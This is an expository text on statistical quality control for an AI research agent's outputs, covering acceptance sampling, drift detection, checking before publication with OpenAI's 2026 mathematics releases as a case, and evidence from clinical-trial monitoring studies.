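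Knowing the direction of an error can reduce the number of results that need rechecking first. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences on using AI to monitor the side effects of medicines, gives the example of software that fails to recognise some serious side effects. The company could review every case the software labelled as non-serious until it has understood and dealt with the problem. The cases labelled as serious can wait, because the missed ones are not among them.

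The laboratory's five random checks of exploratory results find at least one error in about a third of months, even without a shared fault. Holding all 500 results each time would regularly stop exploratory work over an isolated mistake, so the laboratory can instead hold just the results that share a script or data file with the wrong one. For results that guide experiments, it should hold the whole batch, because acting on another wrong result could use up an irreplaceable sample.

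### What one error implies about the rest of the batch

Even an isolated error is evidence about the unchecked results. After 30 checks without an error, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the batch's error rate is below 9.5%. If one of the 30 results is wrong, the upper limit is the rate *p* at which a sample would contain no more than one error 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^30 + 30*p*(1 − *p*)^29 = 0.05.

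The solution is 14.9%. With two errors, the limit rises to 19.5%. These limits apply only to random samples.

Correcting the one error and passing the batch probably leaves many other errors in place. One error in a sample of 30 suggests about 17 in a batch of 500, so about 16 would remain. Under a plan that checks 30 results and allows no errors, a batch in which 5% of the results are wrong passes 21% of the time. If the laboratory instead corrects whatever it finds and then passes the batch, every batch passes, however many errors it contains. In a batch of 500 with 50 wrong results, reviewers would correct three on average, which lowers the error rate only from 10% to 9.4%.

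Drawing new samples until one has no errors is almost as bad. With three attempts, the same batch, with its 5% error rate, would pass 52% of the time.

After a laboratory repairs the fault behind an error, checking a new random sample is more convincing than arguing that the error no longer counts. Excluding the error would leave 29 clean checks and put the upper limit on the error rate at 9.8%. That is sound if the laboratory has repaired the fault everywhere, but people can make the same argument about almost any error once they have seen it.

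Under *MIL-DTL-642E*, a US military parts specification, a supplier may rework a rejected batch or screen out the faulty units, then submit it again. The second inspection is stricter, and the supplier must keep the batch separate from new ones and disclose the earlier rejection. A laboratory can likewise mark which results have been corrected, so that the next reviewer knows to check the corrections.

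### When to tighten and relax the checks

One failed batch may be bad luck, but several in a short time suggest that the agent or its pipeline has become worse. The ISO 2859-1 sampling standard has rules for changing the strictness of inspection in response. Inspection starts at a normal level. Tightened inspection usually allows fewer errors in a sample of the same size, and reduced inspection uses a smaller sample. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives these conditions:

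| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail |
| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive batches pass |
| Normal to reduced | The switching score reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails |
| Tightened to no further acceptance | Five batches fail during tightened inspection |

In the 1999 edition, if the plan allows no more than one error, each passing batch adds two points to the switching score and a failure resets it to zero. Reduced inspection therefore requires 15 passes in a row. The older US military standard required ten, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)*.

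The invented laboratory tries these rules on the results that guide experiments. Each month, it treats the 80 results as a batch and draws 14 of the 28 upgrades at random. A normal month passes with at most one error, and a tightened month passes only with none. In March, unknown to the laboratory, an edit to a shared script raises the error rate from 5% to 15%. The table shows one possible year.

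| Month | Inspection | Errors in 14 checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Normal | 0 | Pass |
| February | Normal | 1 | Pass |
| March | Normal | 2 | Fail |
| April | Normal | 1 | Pass |
| May | Normal | 3 | Fail: tightened from June |
| June | Tightened | 0 | Pass |
| July | Tightened | 1 | Fail: the count of passes restarts |
| August to December | Tightened | 0 each month | Pass: normal from January |

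The laboratory traces the March error but wrongly assumes the fault is isolated. After a second failure in May, it searches more widely and traces the problem to the script. Repairing the script lowers the error rate to 2%.

With only 14 checks, the rules work slowly. At an error rate of 15%, a month under normal inspection fails 64% of the time, so two failures take about three months on average. Even at 5%, there is a 17% chance of two failures in five months. Returning to normal inspection takes longer. At an error rate of 2%, a month under tightened inspection passes three times in four, and five passes in a row take about 13 months on average. The laboratory in the table was lucky to need only seven. Even so, the laboratory could not reach reduced inspection until April of the third year, by which time the agent would probably have changed.

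*Sampling procedure for inspection by attributes* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2000) reproduces the 1999 edition, which was meant mainly for a series of batches long enough for the switching rules to operate. A laboratory with a few dozen checks a month can still use the rule for tightening. To decide when to relax, it can pool its checks instead of counting passes. From June to December, reviewers found one error in 98 random checks. Adding these checks to the discounted record from the earlier example, Beta(0.75, 14.25), gives an estimated error rate of about 1.5%. That is below the 3.5% at which upgrading a spot check to a full one starts to save time, so the laboratory could reduce its random upgrades in January, though not to zero.

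*MIL-STD-1916*, another US military sampling standard, allows inspection to return from tightened to normal only after five consecutive passes and after the supplier has corrected the cause of the failures. It also applies the switches between inspection levels separately to each group of characteristics. A laboratory could treat computations and conclusions as separate groups in the same way, and tighten its checks of conclusions without changing its checks of computations.

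ISO intends failed batches to put economic and psychological pressure on the producer to maintain quality. An AI agent doesn't feel this pressure, so every failure has to be reported to the person who maintains its scripts and instructions.

### Skipping whole batches

For a supplier with a good record, an inspector can go further and leave some batches uninspected. In skip-lot sampling, described in Part 3 of the series (ISO, 2005), each batch has a fixed probability of passing without inspection. Because the choice is random, the supplier can't predict which batches will be inspected.

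The 2026 edition of ISO 2859-1 adds skip-lot sampling as a further stage, with requirements for both the producer and the product. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, notes that "supplier" in the revised rules includes an internal supplier that passes products from one process to another. Such a supplier resembles an AI agent whose output feeds a laboratory's next analysis.

Skipping batches makes a new fault take longer to find. If a bad batch fails inspection 64% of the time and the laboratory inspects half its batches, the average wait for the first failure rises from 1.6 batches to 3.1. The extra wait is only a day or two for daily batches of classified cell images. For monthly batches of results that guide experiments, it means six more weeks of badly chosen experiments, so the laboratory should inspect every batch and take a smaller sample from each.

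### Detecting slow drift

An agent can get worse without failing a batch. If reviewers find one error in 14 checks every month, each month's batch passes under the normal plan, but after six months they have found six errors in 84 checks, or 7%.

A control chart makes such a trend visible. The simplest kind plots the share of wrong results each month and flags any month more than three standard errors above the usual rate. With a usual rate of 2% and 14 checks a month, the limit is about 13%, so two errors in a month would be flagged, but one error every month never would.

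A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from month to month. It can use the scores from the earlier example of Wald's test, which compared error rates of 2% and 10%. Each month, the laboratory adds the new scores to a running total, resets the total to zero if it becomes negative, and investigates if it reaches 2.94.

A month with one error and 13 correct results adds about 0.5 points, so six such months in a row bring the total to 3.0 and raise the alarm. If the true error rate stayed at 2%, a false alarm would occur about once in ten years. Without the reset to zero, a long good period would build up a large negative score that could hide a later decline.

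The laboratory can also monitor the agent's inputs without reviewers. If the share of missing values in incoming files doubles, the old error rate may no longer apply, even if no check has failed.

### Returning to heavier checking after a change

An agent's good track record applies to a specific kind of work done for a specific purpose. It can become out of date when the model is updated, the type of data changes, or the results are put to a new use. A new type of data can expose faults that did not matter before, such as a script that handles dates correctly in one hospital's format but not in another's. A new use can change both the stakes and what counts as an error. If reviewers accepted an approximate ranking of genes for a reading list, that does not show the ranking is good enough for choosing an experiment.

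After any of these changes, the class should return to at least normal checking, and the count of passing batches should restart from zero. How much weight to give the old error record is a separate decision.

CIOMS recommends the same general approach in its AI report. It posted a draft for comment on 1 May 2025 and published the final version on 4 December, according to its *Working Group XIV* web page. The working group, which included regulators, drug companies and academics, agreed on principles rather than technical rules, so the report contains no sample sizes or error limits. It also does not test whether its approach catches more errors.

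In the report, CIOMS bases the amount of human oversight on the harm an undetected mistake could do and on whether the AI works alone or with a person. Software that misses some duplicate reports in a large database does little harm to patients, but software that delays the discovery of a very serious side effect could harm many. A company that leaves people out of a process altogether should justify this with a risk assessment.

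A company can check a new system heavily, and as evidence of good performance accumulates, it may check less often, check fewer outputs or check each one less thoroughly. It should write down in advance the criteria for increasing and reducing its checks, and return to fuller review if performance falls. After a change to the system, reviewers should concentrate on samples that the change affects. For example, if an update alters how an agent handles missing data, they should first draw results from files with missing data.

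CIOMS describes a more formal procedure, the predetermined change control plan, which regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom set out for medical devices that use machine learning. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. CIOMS suggests that the same principles might work for AI in drug safety.

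A laboratory could write a one-page version for its next model update. The page might list the 40 analyses with established answers that the new model must rerun, the largest number of wrong conclusions allowed, and the number of new results that reviewers will fully check before they start checking less. A manufacturer decides when its own software changes, but an AI company may update a model that a laboratory uses over the internet. The laboratory should use a fixed model version where it can and record the version with every result, or it may not know that a reset is due.

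### How the rules fail, and what the records show

An agent that earned light checking on easy tasks may still be checked lightly after its tasks become harder. Suppose 2% of its simple analyses and 20% of its difficult ones are wrong. When 5% of the work is difficult, the overall error rate is 2.9%. If scientists, encouraged by that record, raise the difficult share to 40%, the rate rises to 9.2% although the agent has not changed. The laboratory can see the shift to harder work in the run logs before it shows in the error count, because the class will contain longer runs, more files per analysis or new data formats. The laboratory should then split the class and start the difficult part at normal checking.

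Reviewers may also find fewer errors because they are checking less carefully. CIOMS warns that people are more likely to miss very rare errors than frequent ones, so reviewers become less reliable when an agent rarely makes errors. Suppose reviewers used to find errors in 8% of results and now find them in 3.2%. The drop alone doesn't show whether the agent has improved or the reviewers are missing more. If reviewers still catch 80% of errors, the true rate has fallen from 10% to 4%. But if the true rate is still 10%, their catch rate has fallen from 80% to 32%.

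Other records can help show whether reviewers have become inattentive. Inattentive reviewers tend to spend less time on each check, open fewer data files and write shorter notes, and later experiments keep exposing errors that they passed. A more direct test is to plant known errors. CIOMS suggests using simulated wrong outputs in training to counter complacency, and a laboratory could also add a few to the ordinary review queue. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would find five or fewer of ten planted errors only about 3% of the time. The laboratory has to record which results are planted in a separate file, leave them out of the error rate and remove them before anyone uses them.

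The third danger is that people may change the limit after seeing the result. If the plan allows one error a month and the check finds two, someone may decide that the second was minor. At an error rate of 10%, a month fails 42% of the time if the laboratory counts every error, but only 16% if it always excuses one. To prevent this, the laboratory should fix the limit and the definition of an error before drawing the sample, as clinical trials do when they set quality tolerance limits in advance.

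Dated records expose the practice. One sign is a limit last revised the day after a failed check. Another is that someone changed reviewers' verdicts from "wrong" to "minor" only in months that would otherwise have failed. The monthly error counts can also look suspicious. At an error rate of 10%, about a quarter of months should have exactly two errors in 14 checks, and the chance of no such month in two years is less than 0.1%. If the counts often reach one but never two, someone should reread the original verdicts.

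When a laboratory has a good reason to change a limit, such as a new estimate of what a wrong experiment costs, it can record the reason, finish the current batch under the old limit, and apply the new one from the next batch.

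## Checking before publication

A result needs a more thorough check before publication than it would for internal use. The invented laboratory could trace a faulty script to all 12 analyses that had used it, because its logs listed them. Nobody has a similar list of who has read a published paper or which experiments elsewhere depend on it, so the laboratory would not know whom to warn about an error.

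Other researchers may start building on a result within weeks. OpenAI published ten mathematical results on 1 August 2026. By 10 September, *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) had cited three papers by other mathematicians that reused or strengthened those results.

Readers also take on any checking that the laboratory leaves undone. A full check takes the invented laboratory four hours because its reviewers already have the data, the code and the agent's logs. Suppose an outside group would need 12 hours, and ten groups want to use the result. If each checks it first, they spend 120 hours in total, compared with the laboratory's four. Some groups would check it even if the laboratory already had, so the real saving from an early check is smaller. Nie and colleagues cite Henry Cohn's warning that people who publish AI-generated solutions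 without verifying them can shift substantial work onto other researchers.

### The release of 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 raised this problem on a large scale. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematical problems. It then posted 722 manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that these were the ones OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

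About 42% of the main results have a machine-checked proof in Lean, according to the repository figure cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative put the share released without full verification at about 50%.

A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and dependencies, and updating an obsolete citation.

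Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, but Infobae says outside experts detected the error behind the three withdrawals. Citing an article in The Conversation, Infobae also reports that OpenAI corrected other papers whose conclusions had been invalid. Some or all of these may be among the 14.

A withdrawal within a day is fast. Retraction Watch also describes an editorial that an education journal published in May, in which at least nine of the 31 references cited articles that did not exist or gave the wrong journal or authors. Anyone could have looked these up, but the publisher did not retract the editorial until November.

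The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. This figure depends on where people happened to look in the first day, and some revisions only made a text clearer, so it is not an error rate.

The withdrawals also show why reviewers should start with the results that others depend on. Suppose each of three manuscripts has a 5% chance of containing a fatal error of its own, and two of them also fail if the first one does. The expected number of wrong manuscripts is 0.05 + 2 × (1 − 0.95²), or about 0.25. If a reviewer finds and repairs any error in the first manuscript, the expected number falls to 0.10. If the reviewer instead repairs any error in one dependent manuscript's own argument, it falls only to about 0.20.

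### Errors in 11 OpenAI preprints

Nie and colleagues used their screening system, OSVERIFY, to review 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in its area. The system found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions remained valid after revision.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) names the subjects of four of the preprints: the Kakeya problem in four dimensions, unit distances in the plane, the trilinear Hilbert transform and the quantum geometric Langlands programme. At least one of the 11 preprints probably comes from OpenAI's October release, since Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* lists a solution to the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture among that release's key results. The unit-distance preprint could be a proof that OpenAI announced in May or a later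 paper on the same subject.

Despite these mistakes, a reader who only needed to know whether the main theorems were true could have relied on all 11 papers, but anyone reusing an intermediate step might have picked a wrong one.

A sample of 11 preprints is too small to show that OpenAI's main conclusions are generally right. Even if the preprints had been chosen at random, finding no false conclusion among them would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 24%. They probably were not a random sample, since all of them concerned central problems.

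### Should the verified results have come first?

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs, because many mathematicians already distrust AI. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports his view and those of other critics. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to number theory, his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages.

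Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable, according to Infobae. But he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help readers estimate how reliable the model is in a particular field. For the same reason, a laboratory should sample from all its agent's runs, not just the finished analyses.

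Some critics objected to how the papers were written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, could not understand the paper on one of their own favourite problems. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a show of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, shared the association's statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

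OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers. It said they were at different stages of verification and warned that some without a Lean proof might contain errors. Its stated aim was to enable further progress in mathematics. It promised to add corrections and Lean proofs, withdraw manuscripts it could not fix, and pay for workshops on the results.

There is a reasonable case for releasing early. Delaying a correct proof holds up everyone who could use it, and a specialist elsewhere may notice an error that the company would miss. Even a failed proof can contain a good idea. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examines 38 of the 372 families and extracts lemmas, constructions and methods that others might reuse, leaving their validity for later study. This is a sensible way to treat raw data, but it means ideas from the release are spreading before anyone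 knows whether they are sound.

The case is weaker if verification would take little time. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find their September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. If the October proofs were similar, OpenAI could have formalised many more of them before publishing. However, according to The Indian Express, the September effort used a large group of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars, whereas a single agent produced nearly every October result from a single prompt.

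### The advisory group's recommendations

Before the October release, OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had set up the panel in September, after mathematicians criticised how it had announced its Navier–Stokes result. The panel published its recommendations on 29 September.

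It urged AI companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and not to use the results as marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. It also asked for formal proofs as far as possible, and wanted mathematicians to be able to understand and verify results before other research used them, according to Mediafax.

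OpenAI followed only some of this advice. It published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and an estimate of the average computing used per result, but not the prompts or the computing time for each problem, Engadget reports. It did not name the model either. The panel said its involvement did not validate the results and called publication a first step.

A company cannot publish promptly if it formalises every proof before releasing any. It can come closer to meeting both recommendations by releasing the verified results first and giving a clear status for each of the others. OpenAI's next announcement was much smaller. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* reports that it covered three results in mathematics, computer science and physics, all confirmed in Lean, and that OpenAI planned to open the raw data to independent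 review.

### The May and August proofs

OpenAI had also done more checking before two earlier announcements. In May 2026, it announced that one of its models had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie the same distance apart. *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (Shein, 2026) reports that the company said outside mathematicians had reviewed the result.

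Thomas Bloom, one of those mathematicians, co-authored a paper verifying the proof, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions. In October 2025, Bloom had documented that OpenAI was claiming solutions to problems that other people had already solved. That gave him reason to be sceptical of the new proof, which makes his approval more convincing.

Review by outside specialists is hard to extend to hundreds of results. If each of the 722 manuscripts took one specialist two weeks, reviewing them all would take more than 30 working years.

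For the ten results of 1 August, OpenAI relied on Lean instead. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of the company's Astra model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about 2,000 dollars at the company's prices for an existing model. The manuscripts filled 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

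Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 outside assessments of these results and found no confirmed error in any main result, but the assessments vary in depth. One of the two reviewers of the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture asked for a major revision because several steps were too compressed to verify fully. Sienicki and Sienicki class this as incomplete verification rather than an error.

An early audit reported an error in a printed lemma in the chapter on quantum parallel repetition, but the auditors later withdrew the claim. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, which was not in the manuscript. Before a laboratory announces a correction, someone should check the supposed error against the original file.

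Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between the statement that Lean has checked, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement that the company advertises. A person has to confirm that the first two match, and mistakes are common even when people write the formal statements carefully. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that researchers formalised by hand and reviewed. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the formal versions, and the researchers fixed them before publishing.

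Claims that a result is new need a separate check against earlier literature. OpenAI said in its first press release that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Lean cannot detect this because it checks only whether a proof is valid, not where its ideas came from.

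### Rules at journals and government agencies

Some institutions already require checks before publication. At the American Economic Association, a data editor has overseen the journals' data and code since 2019. Before an accepted paper appears, the editor's team reruns the paper's code and compares the output with the tables and figures. If the data are confidential, the team may need someone with access to run the code instead.

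Every accepted paper gets this check, regardless of its importance. The check finds missing files, undocumented steps and numbers that do not match the code, which are common in AI-written papers too. But it does not establish that the method was right or that the conclusion follows from the numbers.

The US Office of Management and Budget's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2004) sets different requirements for science that federal agencies publish, depending on the stakes. Scientific information is "influential" if it will have a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private-sector decisions. An agency must have such information peer reviewed before releasing it, but has broad discretion over how the review is done.

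A stricter tier covers "highly influential scientific assessments", which are those that could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, that are novel, controversial or precedent-setting, or that are of significant interest to several agencies. Reviewers generally cannot work for the agency that produced the assessment, and the agency must publish a written response to their report. The bulletin exempts urgent health and safety information because a delay could do harm.

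A laboratory can combine the two approaches by rerunning the code behind every number in every paper, as the economists do, and using the OMB criteria to decide which papers also need an outside reviewer. Novelty is a useful criterion for AI-produced work because agents are less reliable on original questions than on familiar ones, and because others have not yet tested a new claim.

### What to check, label and hold back

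The laboratory can check each result in a draft paper, publish it labelled as unchecked, or leave it out. The paper's main claims and everything they depend on need a full check. By the invented laboratory's earlier figures, even a second full check of a main claim saves far more time than it takes. If the laboratory does not have enough hours to check the main claims, it should delay the paper.

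For secondary results, the choice depends on what readers gain and lose. Let *p* be the chance that the result is wrong, *V* the hours that readers save by having a correct result now instead of after a check, and *L* the hours they lose if they all rely on a wrong one. A label reduces that loss to a share *u*, because some readers will check the result before using it, and those checks take them *K* hours in total. Publishing the result with a label is better than holding it back if

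(1 − *p*)*V* > *upL* + *K*.

If the laboratory could check the result within a few days, *V* is small, so the laboratory should check before publishing. The label is mainly for results that the laboratory will not have time to check for months. If readers ignore the label, *u* is 1 and the label does not reduce the loss.

The invented laboratory applies this to two secondary results in its paper on drug resistance, assuming that a label halves the loss (*u* = 0.5).

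| Unchecked result | Chance of error (*p*) | Hours saved if right (*V*) | Hours lost if wrong (*L*) | Readers' checking (*K*) | Expected benefit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of 300 genes | 10% | 40 | 100 | 10 | 36 | 15 |
| Explanation of how the genes cause resistance | 40% | 30 | 300 | 10 | 18 | 70 |

The laboratory publishes the list with a label and holds back the explanation until someone has checked it. The figures are invented, but the 40% is close to the share of interpretations that evaluators rejected in the Kosmos audit.

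Some results should be checked before publication regardless of the calculation. These include results that could lead a doctor to change a patient's treatment, and results without code, data or logs, which readers would have no practical way to check. Urgent warnings, however, should not wait for a check. If an unchecked analysis suggests that a drug is harming people in a trial, the laboratory should immediately tell those responsible for the trial, say that the analysis is unchecked, and start checking it.

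A label is useful only if readers see it with the claim, so it should appear next to the result and list the checks that people or software have done and the other results that depend on it. Xie recorded the formalisation status and dependencies of the families in the October release, so this can be done even for difficult mathematics. Unchecked results should stay out of the abstract and the press release, where there is little room for qualifications.

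A group that publishes hundreds of unchecked results at once can also estimate their error rate by checking a random sample. Suppose 400 manuscripts have no formal proof, and experts check 30 of them, chosen at random, in full and find that two have a false main claim. The group could report an estimated error rate of about 7%, with a 95% upper limit of 19.5%. Checking the sample would take 480 hours at 16 hours per manuscript. The estimate would help readers decide how thoroughly to check any of the other 370 before using it.

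## Whether lighter checking lets more errors through

A tiered scheme saves reviewers' time by checking most results lightly or not at all. It is worthwhile only if the lighter checks miss few serious errors that full checks would catch. The best direct evidence comes from clinical trials. The companies and universities that sponsor trials often used to compare every recorded value with hospital records. Many now check less, and several research groups have measured what the lighter checks miss.

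### Checking trial data against hospital records

Staff at each hospital or clinic in a trial copy information from patients' medical records into a form for the sponsor. In source data verification, a monitor compares the form with the records, usually during a visit. The monitor might find that staff entered a blood pressure of 150 as 105. But if a nurse misread the gauge, the form and the record agree, and the monitor has no reason to suspect a mistake.

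Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, measured how much verification changed the data in 1,168 completed trials from 53 sponsors. In the median trial, verification led to corrections in 1.1% of the values that sites had entered. All methods together, including automatic software queries, corrected 3.7%. Visits devoted mainly to verification can take up to a quarter of a trial's budget, so Sheetz and colleagues concluded that sponsors should stop using verification as their main check.

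Even at 1.1%, a patient whose form contains 500 values would have five or six corrections on average. Sheetz and colleagues could not separate important values from trivial ones. The researchers all worked for drug companies, which pay for monitoring, or for Medidata, the trial software company that supplied the data.

Monitors' visits may do more to uncover missing information. Sites recorded 11.8% of side effects, and 3.6% of serious ones, within a week after a monitor had checked the relevant data, though they would have recorded some of these anyway. Software can flag a missing blood test when the trial plan requires one, but no such requirement would reveal a headache that nobody recorded. Similarly, a laboratory's automated screen can detect that an agent's report lacks a required table, but may not detect that the agent left out an analysis that contradicted its conclusion.

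Sheetz and colleagues also collected 1,376 major or critical problems from audits at eight companies. Of these, 11% concerned verification and 39% concerned source data review, in which a monitor reads the records to see whether the site followed the trial's rules. The two checks differ much as rerunning an agent's code differs from judging its method.

### Randomised comparisons

ADAMON is the largest randomised comparison of full and lighter monitoring across different trials. It randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to one or the other (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017, *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*). Under full monitoring, monitors verified all the data for every patient. Under lighter monitoring, they confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but could verify the other key data for as few as 20% of patients,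 or 50% at sites with noticeable problems.

Auditors who did not know how a site had been monitored then examined the files of 1,618 patients. They counted patients with at least one uncorrected major violation, such as a faulty consent form or an incorrectly measured outcome. The share was 59.2% under lighter monitoring and 64.2% under full monitoring, before adjustment for differences between trials and sites.

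ADAMON was a non-inferiority study, designed to show that lighter monitoring is not worse than full monitoring by more than a margin chosen in advance. Lighter monitoring passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Brosteanu and colleagues set the margin at 0.60 on a logarithmic scale, so lighter monitoring could multiply the odds of a violation by at most 1.8 (e^0.60). They had expected violations in about 7% of patients under full monitoring, and the margin would have allowed a rise to 12%. Violations turned out to be more common than expected, which makes the same margin much more generous. From a starting rate of 50%, it would allow a rise to 65%.

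The result was well inside the margin. Lighter monitoring multiplied the odds of a violation by an estimated 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.39). Full monitoring could have reduced the share of patients with a violation by at most 8.2 percentage points, and it took 2.7 times as much of the monitors' time at the sites.

The combined result may hide a difference in how often sites failed to report serious side effects. Under full monitoring, 23 of the 128 serious side effects that sites had reported late or not at all were never reported (18%), compared with 50 of 162 (31%) under lighter monitoring. That is 3.0 and 5.8 unreported events per 100 audited patients, respectively. Brosteanu and colleagues did not design the study to compare these numbers, and a few bad sites could account for much of the gap. But a laboratory that counts all errors together could miss a similar increase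 in its most harmful ones.

Neither kind of monitoring seemed to prevent new violations, since sites did not consistently commit fewer with later patients. Brosteanu and colleagues partly blame trial rules that were too complicated or ambiguous.

A French study called OPTIMON, described in Katharina Klatte's doctoral thesis, which includes her Cochrane review of monitoring studies, had a less clear result. The researchers randomly assigned 83 sites in 22 studies to lighter or full monitoring and analysed 759 participants from 68 of those sites. Uncorrected major problems affected 40% of participants under lighter monitoring and 34% under full monitoring. After adjustment, the estimated relative difference was 8% in favour of full monitoring, with an upper confidence limit of 22%. The largest difference the researchers would accept was 11%, so OPTIMON did not show that lighter monitoring was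 non-inferior. This does not prove that lighter monitoring was worse, because the estimate was within the margin, but the researchers could not rule out a difference twice as large as the margin.

The difference depended on the type of problem. Under lighter monitoring, 12% of participants had a major problem with their eligibility for the study, compared with 6% under full monitoring. Consent problems were less common under lighter monitoring, at 7% compared with 10%. The monitors doing the lighter checks had a tested procedure for checking signatures remotely, so a light check designed for one kind of error may work as well as a general inspection.

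Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* combines the two studies and gives a risk ratio of 1.03, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.33. Lighter monitoring might therefore leave anywhere from about a fifth fewer participants with a major problem to a third more. Cochrane has moderate certainty that lighter monitoring is not inferior.

### Choosing which sites to visit

Sponsors can also save time by visiting only the sites that seem to have problems. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) tested this approach in three cancer trials. The study, TEMPER, used warning signs called triggers, such as late forms, slow answers to data questions or an unusual number of serious side effects. Monitors visited 42 sites that had set off triggers and 42 similar sites that the trial teams would not normally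 have visited at that time.

Monitors found a new major or critical problem at 88.1% of the triggered sites and 81.0% of the untriggered sites, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the problems concerned re-consent, in which patients sign again after an update to the drug's safety information. Without the re-consent problems, the figures were 85.7% and 59.5%, a clear difference. A committee that did not know which sites were triggered had recommended this second analysis before anyone saw the results, so it is more credible than one chosen afterwards. Even so, a sponsor that skipped the untriggered sites would have missed serious problems at more than half of them.

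Only three triggers were even modestly linked to problems: slow answers to data questions, departures from the trial plan and general concern among the trial team. High recruitment and late forms, which many sponsors use as triggers, had no clear value. A laboratory should test each rule in its screen the same way, by comparing full checks of results the rule flagged with full checks of results it did not flag.

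In a smaller study that Klatte describes, researchers compared 12 sites chosen by a statistical score with nine low-scoring sites, some of which local teams had suspected of having problems. Monitors found major problems at 11 of the 12 but only two of the nine. Cochrane's combined estimate is that triggered sites are 1.83 times as likely as other sites to have a major problem, but the confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 6.55 and the certainty is low.

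Trials with a higher risk rating may not have more errors. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* reports that, among 43 studies, those rated high-risk had fewer problems, probably because teams plan such studies more carefully. This is another reason for a laboratory to estimate error rates separately from the stakes.

### The cost of finding the remaining errors

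In START, an international HIV trial with 4,371 participants at 196 sites, statisticians monitored the data centrally and local staff did their own checks twice a year. Some sites, chosen at random, also had annual visits from outside monitors. According to Klatte, researchers recorded a major problem for 6.4% of participants at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others. The figure is higher at the visited sites because the outside monitors found more of the problems there.

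The visits took 16,599 hours and cost about 2 million dollars. If half the participants were at visited sites, the visits revealed problems in about 57 extra people, or one for roughly every 290 hours of visits. Under the invented laboratory's rule, the visits are worthwhile only if missing such a problem would waste more than 290 hours on average. Cochrane reports that none of the missed problems seriously affected patient safety or the validity of the trial's results. It rates the evidence that central monitoring missed a small number of problems as moderate.

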